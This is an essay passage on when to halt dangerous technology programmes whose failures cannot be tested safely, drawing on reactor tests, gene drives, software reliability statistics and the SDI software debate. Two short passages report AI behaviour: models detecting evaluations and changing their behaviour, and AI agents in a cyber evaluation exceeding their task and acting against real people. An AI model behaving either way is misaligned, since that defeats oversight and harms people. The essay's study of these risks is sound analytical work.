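# When to Halt a Hazardous Technology Programme Whose Failures Cannot Be Tested Safely

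## What makes a failure impossible to test safely

Engineers usually learn how much a dangerous technology can withstand by making it fail on purpose. Carmakers drive new models into barriers, and manufacturers of pressure vessels fill them until they burst. Engineers then examine the wreck to see which part gave way and under what load, strengthen that part, and test again. Some failures may do too much harm for anyone to cause them deliberately, such as a reactor accident, the escape of an organism that can alter a whole species, or an AI model acting against its developers' wishes outside its test environment. Whoever runs, funds or regulates a programme that risks such a failure has to decide whether to continue without the knowledge a test would give, continue under conditions, or stop.

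A test in December 2019 shows how much engineers can learn from the ordinary method. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, they used large hydraulic pistons to compress, stretch and bend a copy of the liquid hydrogen tank of the Space Launch System, the rocket for the US Moon missions. According to NASA, the tank withstood more than 260% of expected flight loads over five hours before it buckled and ruptured. The buckling began where Boeing's analysts had predicted, at a load within 3% of their prediction. Boeing's test manager took the match as validation of the structural models, which gave engineers grounds to trust their calculations for tanks they would not test to failure.

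The engineers could do this because their copy was structurally identical to the tank that would fly, a rupture on the test stand hurt nobody, and a metal tank behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Other technologies lack one or more of these advantages.

### Three obstacles to a test

Some failures cannot be reproduced in a test because they appear only at full scale or after decades of use. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out that engineers usually build a full-scale prototype of something small, such as a jet engine, and use it to work out the faults. They cannot do this for the Aswan Dam or a large bridge. Such a structure may also be in use for 100 years, so it would make little sense to wait for weaknesses to appear in a prototype before starting on the next one.

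Other failures are easy to cause but impossible to contain, so the test would itself be the accident. Gene drives are the clearest case. Normally a gene has an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises those odds, in some designs to near certainty, which lets a genetic change spread through a wild population. Biologists hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive rats. A self-propagating drive has no built-in limit, and Kevin Esvelt (2025) writes in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation* that releasing one "isn't a trial – it's deployment". A single pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry the drive past any geographic barrier. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min, Olejarz and colleagues, 2019), which Esvelt co-wrote, says that a positive result from a trial in large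 wild populations would, by definition, mean international spread. Project Pluto, a cancelled US plan for a nuclear-powered cruise missile, met a similar obstacle, because a flight test would have sent an unshielded reactor through the open air.

The remaining obstacle is that the system behaves differently under test, so nobody can trust the result. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In ordinary driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice in Scientific American's *Volkswagen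 Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. AI models also often detect that they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response, according to Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026).

These obstacles are worse in combination. Inspectors could get round Volkswagen's software by measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road, where a bad result would do little further harm. That remedy isn't safe for a system that can recognise a test and whose failure in real use would be a disaster, because the only trustworthy trial is real use, where nothing would contain the failure.

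### Weinberg's trans-science

Weinberg used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. The category is wider than dams, and his main examples came from nuclear policy.

One of Weinberg's examples concerned low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. Standard-setting bodies at the time accepted a yearly dose to the public of roughly 150 millirems, about one two-hundredth as much. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Weinberg calculated that detecting this rise by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at 60%. Even then, finding no effect would show only that an effect was improbable, since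 no finite experiment can prove a dose harmless.

The other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts can list the sequences of component failures that would lead to one, and tests often show how reliable each component is. Combining those figures gave a chance of about one accident in ten million years of reactor operation. Weinberg thought such calculations suspect, partly because the result was so small and partly because nobody could prove that the list of failures was complete. Checking the figure by observation would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

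By the mid-1980s, when Weinberg returned to the subject in *Science and Its Limits*, he could compare the estimates with some operating experience. An official 1975 study had put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in 1979, after plants of that general type had operated for only about 700 reactor-years. Weinberg thought differences between that reactor and the ones in the study could account for most of the discrepancy, but he still concluded that proof of such estimates had to wait for operating experience.

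A single hazard can raise both scientific and trans-scientific questions. Weinberg considered it scientifically indisputable that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the designers had taken further measures. He thought the question of whether all the rods could ever fail together was trans-scientific, and experts with sound credentials disagreed about it. He believed scientists owed the public an honest account of which questions science could answer, and he looked to formal hearings and politics to settle the rest.

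*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to *Minerva* with the same title as the essay the journal had published, proposed that Weinberg separate questions that science is inherently unable to answer from those it cannot answer yet. Anyone considering halting a programme needs this distinction. If research could answer the question, there is a reason to wait for it and a natural condition for restarting, but there is neither if science can never answer it.

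### Expensive tests, unsafe tests and irreversible failures

Weinberg described his mouse and reactor experiments as impractically expensive, but he did not call them unsafe, and the two problems have different remedies. Breeding 8 billion mice would expose no member of the public to radiation, and a cheaper method might one day make the question answerable. With a gene drive, a handful of organisms may be enough to invade a new population, according to *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017). A test release would therefore cost very little, but no increase in its budget would make it safe.

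The reactor experiment has both problems to some extent. A thousand reactors running for 10,000 years give ten million reactor-years. At the accident rate Weinberg quoted, the experimenters should expect about one catastrophic accident in that time. Without that accident, they would learn only an upper limit on how often such accidents happen.

It also matters whether anyone can repair the damage. NASA could build another tank. After Three Mile Island, the world's other light-water reactors kept running, and by the time of Weinberg's later essay they had added about 1,500 reactor-years without another core melt, which gave engineers some evidence about the odds. In the Volkswagen case, EPA officials began approving modifications to the cars in 2017, although nobody could retrieve the nitrogen oxides already in the air. A self-propagating gene drive is much harder to correct. Esvelt writes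 that the only recall method researchers have robustly demonstrated is another drive that overwrites the original change, and that even this might at best preserve ecological safety but not public trust. Operating experience cannot settle the risk of such a failure in time to be useful, because the harm would have to happen first.

### Terms for the decision

The *worst credible failure* of a system is the most harmful failure that current knowledge cannot rule out. The phrase comes from an older nuclear term, the "maximum credible accident". During the 1950s, companies that wanted to build reactors in the United States had to describe the radiation doses from such an accident, and their assumptions varied widely, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A US reactor rule, as published on FindLaw, still refers to hazards "not exceeded by those from any accident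 considered credible".

Engineers can disagree about which accidents are credible. Weinberg reported that Soviet engineers had until recently built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells because they thought the accident such a shell guards against was not credible, while American reactors had the shells. The argument over credibility continues, and a US executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic" risks.

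If a failure counts as credible until knowledge rules it out, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to leave it off the list. This approach has drawbacks. Weinberg observed that an unlikely event seems to become more plausible once the public begins to discuss it, and that American reactors had accumulated layer upon layer of safety systems. He still judged the American emphasis on safety to be an advantage.

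A *test path* is a sequence of feasible tests that would show whether the worst credible failure can happen and how bad it would be. *Containment* means the barriers, distance or isolation that keep a failure during a test from harming anyone outside the test. The tank at Marshall had both, but a self-propagating gene drive has neither once it is outdoors.

A *gate* is a point that a programme may not pass until it has produced stated evidence and a reviewer has accepted it. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, by a scientific working group, recommends something close to this for malaria. Testing would proceed in stages, each exposing people and the environment more than the last, with safety and efficacy criteria for moving on. The paper also notes that gates are hard to place here because the mosquitoes, once outside the laboratory, may keep spreading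 after releases stop, which blurs the boundary between stages.

A *pause* is a temporary stop, meant to end once particular repairs or checks are complete. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute committed to tightening controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessing how it designed them. It made these changes and resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

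A *halt* is a stop to development that has no fixed end and lifts only when the programme meets stated conditions. Esvelt and Gemmell proposed one without using the word. They argued that scientists should not develop self-propagating drives in a target species unless the purpose is to fight a true plague such as malaria and there is a realistic path to agreement among every affected nation. They gave three reasons why they might be wrong, but replied that each requires luck: laboratory work with proper safeguards does no obvious harm, the US National Academies had recommended field trials, and an unauthorised release might even win applause.

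### The questions in order

A decision about a programme with an untestable failure can then proceed through five questions.

1. **How sure must the decision-makers be that the worst credible failure will not happen?** The answer depends on how much harm the failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. It belongs first because otherwise the tests that happen to be available tend to set the standard.

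2. **Is there a smaller test of the same failure?** Gene drive researchers have proposed "daisy" drives, which make the same genetic change but run out after some generations. A test like this helps only if the small version fails in the way the large one would.

3. **Can a facility hold the failure?** If one can, a full-scale test becomes possible again. The containment then needs evidence of its own, since an error about the walls turns the test into the accident.

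4. **Can calculation replace the test?** NASA's engineers could trust their structural models because they had broken a real tank. Weinberg's doubts about reactor estimates concerned calculations without such a check.

5. **What should the programme do if every answer is no?** It can proceed and accept the remaining risk, stop at a gate until better evidence exists, or halt. Delay has victims too. Esvelt, who wants successful trials of localised drives before anyone releases a self-propagating one, still calls a single day of unnecessary delay in the fight against malaria "a moral catastrophe".

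## How much testing would be enough

Once decision-makers have decided how rare the worst credible failure must be, they can calculate how much testing would show that a system meets that target. If the failure must be very rare, the system would usually need far more testing than anyone could carry out, even if every test succeeds.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability of failure, p, on every trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)^n. After n successes in a row, engineers want to know how large p could be without making that record very surprising. By convention they treat a record as very surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so they look for the value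 of p at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the equation gives np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 successes in a row, engineers can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about 3% of the time.

The rule also works for continuous running, with failure-free hours in place of trials, if the system is equally likely to fail in any hour. It can be used in reverse to calculate how much testing a target requires.

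| Target | Failure-free testing needed (95% confidence) | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per million hours | 3 million hours | about 340 years |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years |
| One failure per trillion hours | 3 trillion hours | about 340 million years |

The last two targets are real requirements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil airliners, and less than one failure per trillion hours for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. The airliner target is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

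Testing many units at once shortens the wait, but a thousand units would still need 340 years to meet the airliner target. A single failure would raise the total testing required from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

The same calculation shows how little engineers in the mid-1980s could learn from the reactor record. Taken alone, 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt put the 95% upper bound at about one melt per 500 reactor-years, while the official estimate that Weinberg wanted to check was one per 20,000.

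### Why nobody can test software to this standard

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, applied this reasoning to software that controls aircraft, reactors and weapons. They started from a requirement of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten copies on test, the average wait would be about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

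Programmers fix each fault as they find it, and statisticians have built "reliability growth" models to predict how much this improves the program. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

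The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also describe tests of a command and control system in which, between the 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test rose almost twelvefold but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

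Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the flight standard in about 16 months. This does not help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second, but it could help with a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. Under UK nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands. The plant relies on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability it needs.

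### What a clean record says about the future

An operator may care more about how long the system will keep working than about an upper bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini estimated this time using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They represented an observer with almost no prior knowledge by initially treating all failure rates as equally likely.

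Suppose the system then runs for T hours without failing. The observer's revised belief about the failure rate λ has the density T·e^(−λT). If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over the revised belief gives

chance of surviving another t hours = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has only about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure for the system to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. This is consistent with the rule of three, since under the same revised belief there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T.

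Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this starting point is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test began. The test raised that figure by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from what the observer already believed.

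A good record on earlier projects might supply some of that confidence, but not much. If a development method has succeeded on all n past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. This estimate is also valid only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

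None of this rules out extremely reliable software. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this only because very many switches had been in service and people could tolerate the failures that occurred.

### What breaks the sums

All these figures assume that trials are independent, test conditions match real use, and the system stays the same. When one of these assumptions fails, the true uncertainty is usually larger than calculated.

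Test runs are most obviously not independent when testers repeat the same test. A program given the same input in the same internal state will normally give the same answer, so running it a thousand times adds nothing to running it once. Backup systems may not fail independently either. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the computer takes a majority vote every second. Butler and Finelli calculated that the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they do not.

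Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testers also can't easily confirm that a particular set of versions fails independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

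Test conditions matter because a system's failure rate depends on its setting. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Engineers can put a metal structure under more stress than it will meet in service, as NASA did with its rocket tank, and infer that it will withstand less. They can rarely test software this way, because its failures come from unusual combinations of events rather than from a single stress they can increase. If a system can detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, even millions of test hours without a failure may provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

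A repair meant to make a system safer can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. When the reliability target is strict, much of the testing therefore has to be repeated for each new version. Anyone counting failures in test runs of an AI model faces the same problem.

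Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, which were to accept a lower reliability requirement or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Civil aviation chose the second for software. Its certification guidelines described good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods could not support one. Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than was needed. Airliners do at least gather operating experience with each flight, whereas a system built for a single nuclear war would have no such experience to draw on.

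### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied networks of satellites and ground-based weapons that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. Most of this would happen too quickly for people to intervene.

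David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on its computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he said that his conclusions did not rest on politics and that he had not previously objected to defence research.

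Parnas began his argument with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system that continuous mathematics can describe, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity. Programmers make it reliable by trial and error, and Parnas knew of no large system that had gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to military aircraft software required ground tests and then flight tests under near-battle conditions, and faults still appeared in combat.

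SDI could not follow that route. A realistic test would need a mass missile attack, with nuclear explosions and an enemy using decoys and countermeasures that the designers had never seen. Programmers also could not count on repairing the software once it was in use, because a nuclear war would be over too quickly. Parnas described how other military software had been repaired in the field, with programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter and debugging notes left on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Without a realistic test of the SDI software, he wrote, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

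John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. But Parnas had not relied on such a law. His essay on mathematical proof mainly argued that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. The proofs he had seen were also for programs of well under 500 lines.

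### The reply: test it in parts

The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* judged that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years, but agreed with Parnas that there could never be a full-scale test short of a war.

The group pointed out that the United States had never tested its nuclear missile force at full scale either, but trusted it anyway. One reason was that the missiles work independently. If missiles of a given type have hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion of hits in a real attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. A defence would be harder to test if all its parts depended on close coordination, because faults might then appear only when the whole system was under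 load.

The panel therefore recommended a looser design. Satellites would form local battle groups that could act largely on their own, without a central database tracking every object in the sky. Engineers could test a few battle groups and infer how the full system would perform. The panel estimated that in certain cases tight coordination improved performance by only about 20%, and it thought that giving up this gain was worthwhile to get a system that engineers could build and test. It criticised the programme's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later.

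This was the most substantial answer to Parnas, because it was meant to provide the independence that the statistics require. But battle groups running the same software would share its faults, so an unexpected Soviet decoy that fooled one group could fool them all. The missile comparison also relied on a modest standard, since twenty tests are enough to establish that a missile works roughly 80% of the time but could not show that a defence would stop nearly every warhead.

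### The congressional study

For the 1986 fiscal year, Congress ordered its research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study whether SDI was feasible, including its software. The study's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. OTA's *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability, meaning one "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of expected performance. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer.

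OTA based this on judgement and past experience, since it had no way to calculate the probability. Supporters of SDI often compared its software to the US long-distance telephone network, which was also huge and very dependable. OTA listed seven features of dependable systems, including heavy use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and failures with minor consequences. The telephone network had all seven, while SDI lacked five and its design was not far enough along to judge the other two. Even the telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair. Engineers who worked on its switches told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably at first, despite rigorous tests.

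The Soviet Union could also have forced software revisions by introducing new countermeasures, and each revision would have needed new tests. Simulation could have helped, and the programme was planning a National Test-Bed that an Air Force colonel, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, called "the wind tunnel for SDI". But engineers check a wind tunnel's results against real flights, and OTA could not see where the data to check a simulated nuclear battle would come from.

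The SDI Organization, which ran the programme, replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It also said the military had deployed earlier systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without complete tests. In *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, also rejected OTA's finding.

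OTA raised a stronger consideration in SDI's favour. The defence might deter an attack even if the United States could not be sure it would work, because Soviet planners could not rule out that it would. For the first phase, which OTA expected to stop at most a modest fraction of Soviet warheads, the risk of a software failure might therefore seem acceptable. That risk would be much harder to accept if the United States gave up its other means of deterrence and relied on the defence alone. The amount of testing SDI needed thus depended on how heavily the government meant to rely on it.

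OTA also described a middle position, held by some software developers who were unsure whether the system was feasible. They would build it in stages, test each stage realistically, and stop if they could not show that the system was trustworthy. They recognised that the country would have to keep its other options open in the meantime, which could be expensive.

### What became of the programme

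Parnas's objection reached senior officials but did not stop the work. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985), a White House staff file, contains his letter and at least two of the essays. In May 1986, the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986) went to Congress with a letter defending a $4.8 billion request for the next fiscal year. By 1988 the programme was proposing to deploy a first phase in the 1990s.

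The United States never deployed the space-based shield. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the goal to protection against limited strikes. In 1993, after the Soviet Union broke up, Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the SDI Organization and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The software dispute may have added to doubts in Congress, but the programme had survived it for years, and the end of the Soviet threat is a more obvious reason for the change.

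Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, has the same testing problem, and it is again meant to include interceptors in space. Its engineers can shoot down individual test missiles and simulate far larger battles than their predecessors could in the 1980s. They still cannot stage a mass attack by an enemy who is trying to defeat the system, so Parnas's objection applies to any version that has to stop such an attack.

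## Looking for a smaller test of the same failure

When engineers cannot safely make a whole system fail, they may still be able to run a *surrogate test* on a smaller, weaker or partial version of it. The Eastport group, for example, proposed testing a few satellite battle groups instead of the whole missile defence. Engineers can run such a test in four main ways, each of which relies on something true of the substitute also being true of the full-scale system.

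| Surrogate test | What must carry over |
|---|---|
| The whole system at reduced power | The same physical process causes the failure at both power levels, and no new process starts in between |
| A scale model | The ratios that control the failure, such as hot metal to cooling water, are about the same in the model |
| One component | The component meets the conditions it would meet in the full system, and its failure does not depend on the missing parts |
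| One stage of the accident | The stage starts from realistic conditions, and engineers have evidence about the stages before and after it |

To judge whether a programme has a test path, engineers can write out the failure as a chain of events, from the first fault to the harm outside, and ask which feasible test covers each link. They should also predict the result of each test before running it. If they are wrong about a mild test, they have little reason to trust their forecast for a severe one.

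Project Rover, a US programme to build a nuclear rocket engine, shows how well a partial test can work. Its Kiwi reactors heated hydrogen and blew it out of a nozzle. In November 1962, flashes in one reactor's exhaust showed that its core was breaking up, and engineers later found that vibration had broken almost all of its fuel elements. Harold Finger, who ran the project for NASA and the US Atomic Energy Commission, refused to allow another hot run until engineers had found the cause. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 6*, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory told him that this would kill the programme. In 1963 engineers blew cold gas through similar cores with no nuclear reaction under way, and the cores vibrated again. The gas flow was causing the damage, so a test without fission could reproduce it.

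### Runaway reactors

In a runaway, a reactor's power rises faster than its operators can control. This kind of failure seems well suited to tests at reduced power, because engineers can start with mild surges and work up to larger ones.

Engineers from Argonne National Laboratory ran tests of this kind in 1953 on BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor in the Idaho desert. The cooling water also kept the chain reaction going by slowing the neutrons. The engineers expected a power surge to boil the water and the steam to push water out of the core, making the reaction die down. To check this, they used springs to shoot a control rod out of the core, let the power climb, and then repeated the test with larger surges. They described each surge by its period, the time the power takes to multiply by about 2.7, so a shorter period means a more violent surge.

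The reactor shut itself down each time. Since a new reactor was about to replace it, the engineers decided to end the tests with a surge large enough to start melting the fuel. Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* reports that they expected the surge to release about 80 megajoules and melt about 4% of the fuel plates. They ran the test on 22 July 1954 from a trailer half a mile away. The surge had a period of 2.6 milliseconds and released about 135 megajoules. It melted most of the fuel plates, burst the reactor tank and threw pieces of fuel 200 to 300 feet. Idaho National Laboratory compares the explosion to three or four sticks of dynamite.

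The engineers had underestimated the energy by about 40% but the melting by a factor of more than ten, because the extra energy heated much more of the fuel past its melting point. Dietrich blamed the uncertainty of extrapolating from very few earlier tests with cool water. He could not tell whether a simple steam explosion had caused the destruction, since no previous test had approached those conditions.

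Engineers at another Idaho reactor, SPERT-I, tried to find out where damage changed from minor to destructive. Earlier tests on reactors of this type had done little harm at periods longer than about 8 milliseconds, and BORAX-I had exploded at 2.6. The SPERT engineers shortened the period in steps. Surges with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds melted up to about 3% of the core, and the pressures matched the trend from the milder tests.

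On 5 November 1962 the SPERT I team ran a test with a reactor period of 3.2 milliseconds. The surge released about 31 megajoules, less than a quarter of the energy at BORAX-I, and the reactor shut itself down much as predicted. About 15 milliseconds after the power peaked, a sudden rise in pressure destroyed the core. The pressure reached several thousand pounds per square inch, according to the *SPERT Project. Quarterly Technical Report, October-December 1962*. In their *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (1964), Miller, Sola and McCardell wrote that the explosion was "qualitatively absent in all previous tests" and in that sense not predictable.

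They thought the most likely trigger was water trapped between melting fuel plates, which flashed into steam and scattered hot metal into the surrounding water. That would have made more steam and let aluminium in the plates react with the water, which released about another 4 megajoules. The engineers had recognised beforehand that melting might create a new source of pressure. But the milder tests gave no sign that the next test would do so, even after some fuel had melted.

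SPERT-I is a warning for anyone who relies on tests at reduced power, or who infers what a large AI model will do from smaller ones. Every measurement up to 4.6 milliseconds fitted a smooth trend, and the forecast for the power surge itself was right. The engineers discovered the explosion only because they could risk destroying the core, which was small and held few radioactive fission products. Less than 0.7% of those products escaped into the air.

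### Kiwi-TNT

Project Rover's engineers also had to consider what would happen if a nuclear rocket crashed or ran out of control during a launch. They began with partial tests. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Kiwi Transient Nuclear Test* lists drop-tower and rocket-sled tests of whether an impact could compress a core enough to start a chain reaction. One series of these tests was done at one-third scale. Other experiments covered water suddenly entering a reactor, as in an ocean crash, and using explosives to break up a reactor in flight.

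None of these tests could show how much energy a full-size runaway would release or where the radioactive material would go. On 12 January 1965 the engineers therefore destroyed a complete Kiwi reactor at Jackass Flats, Nevada, in a test called Kiwi-TNT, for Transient Nuclear Test. They mounted the reactor on a railway car, removed some of the material that normally absorbed neutrons, and modified the control drums to turn about 100 times faster than usual. According to Time's *Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats*, they hung a steel net to catch debris, withdrew to a control building two miles away and waited for a wind that would carry the fallout away from inhabited parts of Nevada. They relied mainly on distance and the wind to keep the fallout away from people. Later engineers would build test stands to capture a nuclear rocket's exhaust.

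Fultyn (1968), in *Environmental Effects of the Kiwi-TNT Effluent*, compared the results with the final predictions.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fissions | 9 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of the core vaporised | about 36% | 5–20% |
| Share of fission products released to the cloud | 75% | about 67% |

The Los Alamos team had said that its estimate of the reaction might be wrong by a factor of two to three, and the measured number of fissions fell just inside that range. The reactor released about 10,000 megajoules, or roughly 2.4 tonnes of TNT, but most of this became heat, and the blast was only about as strong as 100 to 150 pounds of TNT. Fragments landed as far as 2,000 feet away.

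Radiation was a much greater danger than the blast. Fultyn estimated that it would probably have killed anyone within about 300 feet and injured people out to about 750 feet. Aircraft followed the cloud across Death Valley and later picked up a weak signal over the Pacific between Los Angeles and Santa Barbara. Air samplers in Los Angeles and San Diego also detected it. The highest dose measured off the site was 5.7 millirads, about 15 miles from the reactor. For gamma rays, that is about 4% of what Weinberg gave as the accepted yearly limit for the public. None of the 74 milk samples that health officials collected contained fresh fission products.

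Rover's engineers used the test to measure the danger zone for this kind of accident and to check their models of the reaction. Their fallout forecast proved too pessimistic, partly because they had assumed about three times as many fissions as occurred and too light a wind.

The full-scale test to destruction covered only one of the ways the engine could fail, and the engineers eventually needed results for others. The test reactor held no fission products from earlier running, whereas one that failed late in a flight would hold a great many. Fultyn thought engineers could allow for this by extrapolation. He was more cautious about loss-of-coolant accidents, which had become the main concern by 1968. In those accidents, fission products would escape gradually, at rates that depended on the element and on how long the reactor had been running.

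### Scale models and emergency cooling

Loss of coolant was also the main worry for the much larger reactors that generate electricity. If a big pipe broke, the cooling water would flash into steam and escape, and the fuel would keep producing heat even after the chain reaction had stopped. Emergency systems would have to pump in fresh water before the fuel melted. Nobody would break the main pipe of a full-size power station to test these systems, so engineers built models.

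A model cannot copy the full-size reactor in every respect. If engineers shrink every length by a factor *k*, surface areas shrink by *k*² and volumes by *k*³, so the model has *k* times as much surface for each litre of water. A model with one-fiftieth of the volume has about 3.7 times as much (the cube root of 50), so its hot metal walls will boil the water more readily than those of the full-size reactor.

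Engineers can change the shape or the flow to correct for one such effect, but this usually makes another worse. Ship designers have the same difficulty. A 1/25-scale model makes waves of the right shape if it moves at one-fifth of the ship's speed, but to reproduce the effects of the water's viscosity, it would have to move at 25 times the ship's speed. Designers therefore match the waves and calculate the friction separately.

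The problem is harder in reactors because the process that matters most can change during an accident. Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016), in *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling*, explain that engineers can derive the ratios a model must match to behave like the plant, but cannot match them all at once. They conclude that some distortion is inevitable for a system as complex as a power reactor.

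This became a regulatory problem in the United States in 1971. Engineers in Idaho had built Semiscale, a test rig with a core about nine inches across, heated by electricity instead of uranium. Between November 1970 and March 1971, they let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts that after some simulated accidents, steam pressure in the pipes kept any of the emergency water from reaching the core. When the engineers explained this in Washington, many listeners were reluctant to believe that the results could be extrapolated to large reactors.

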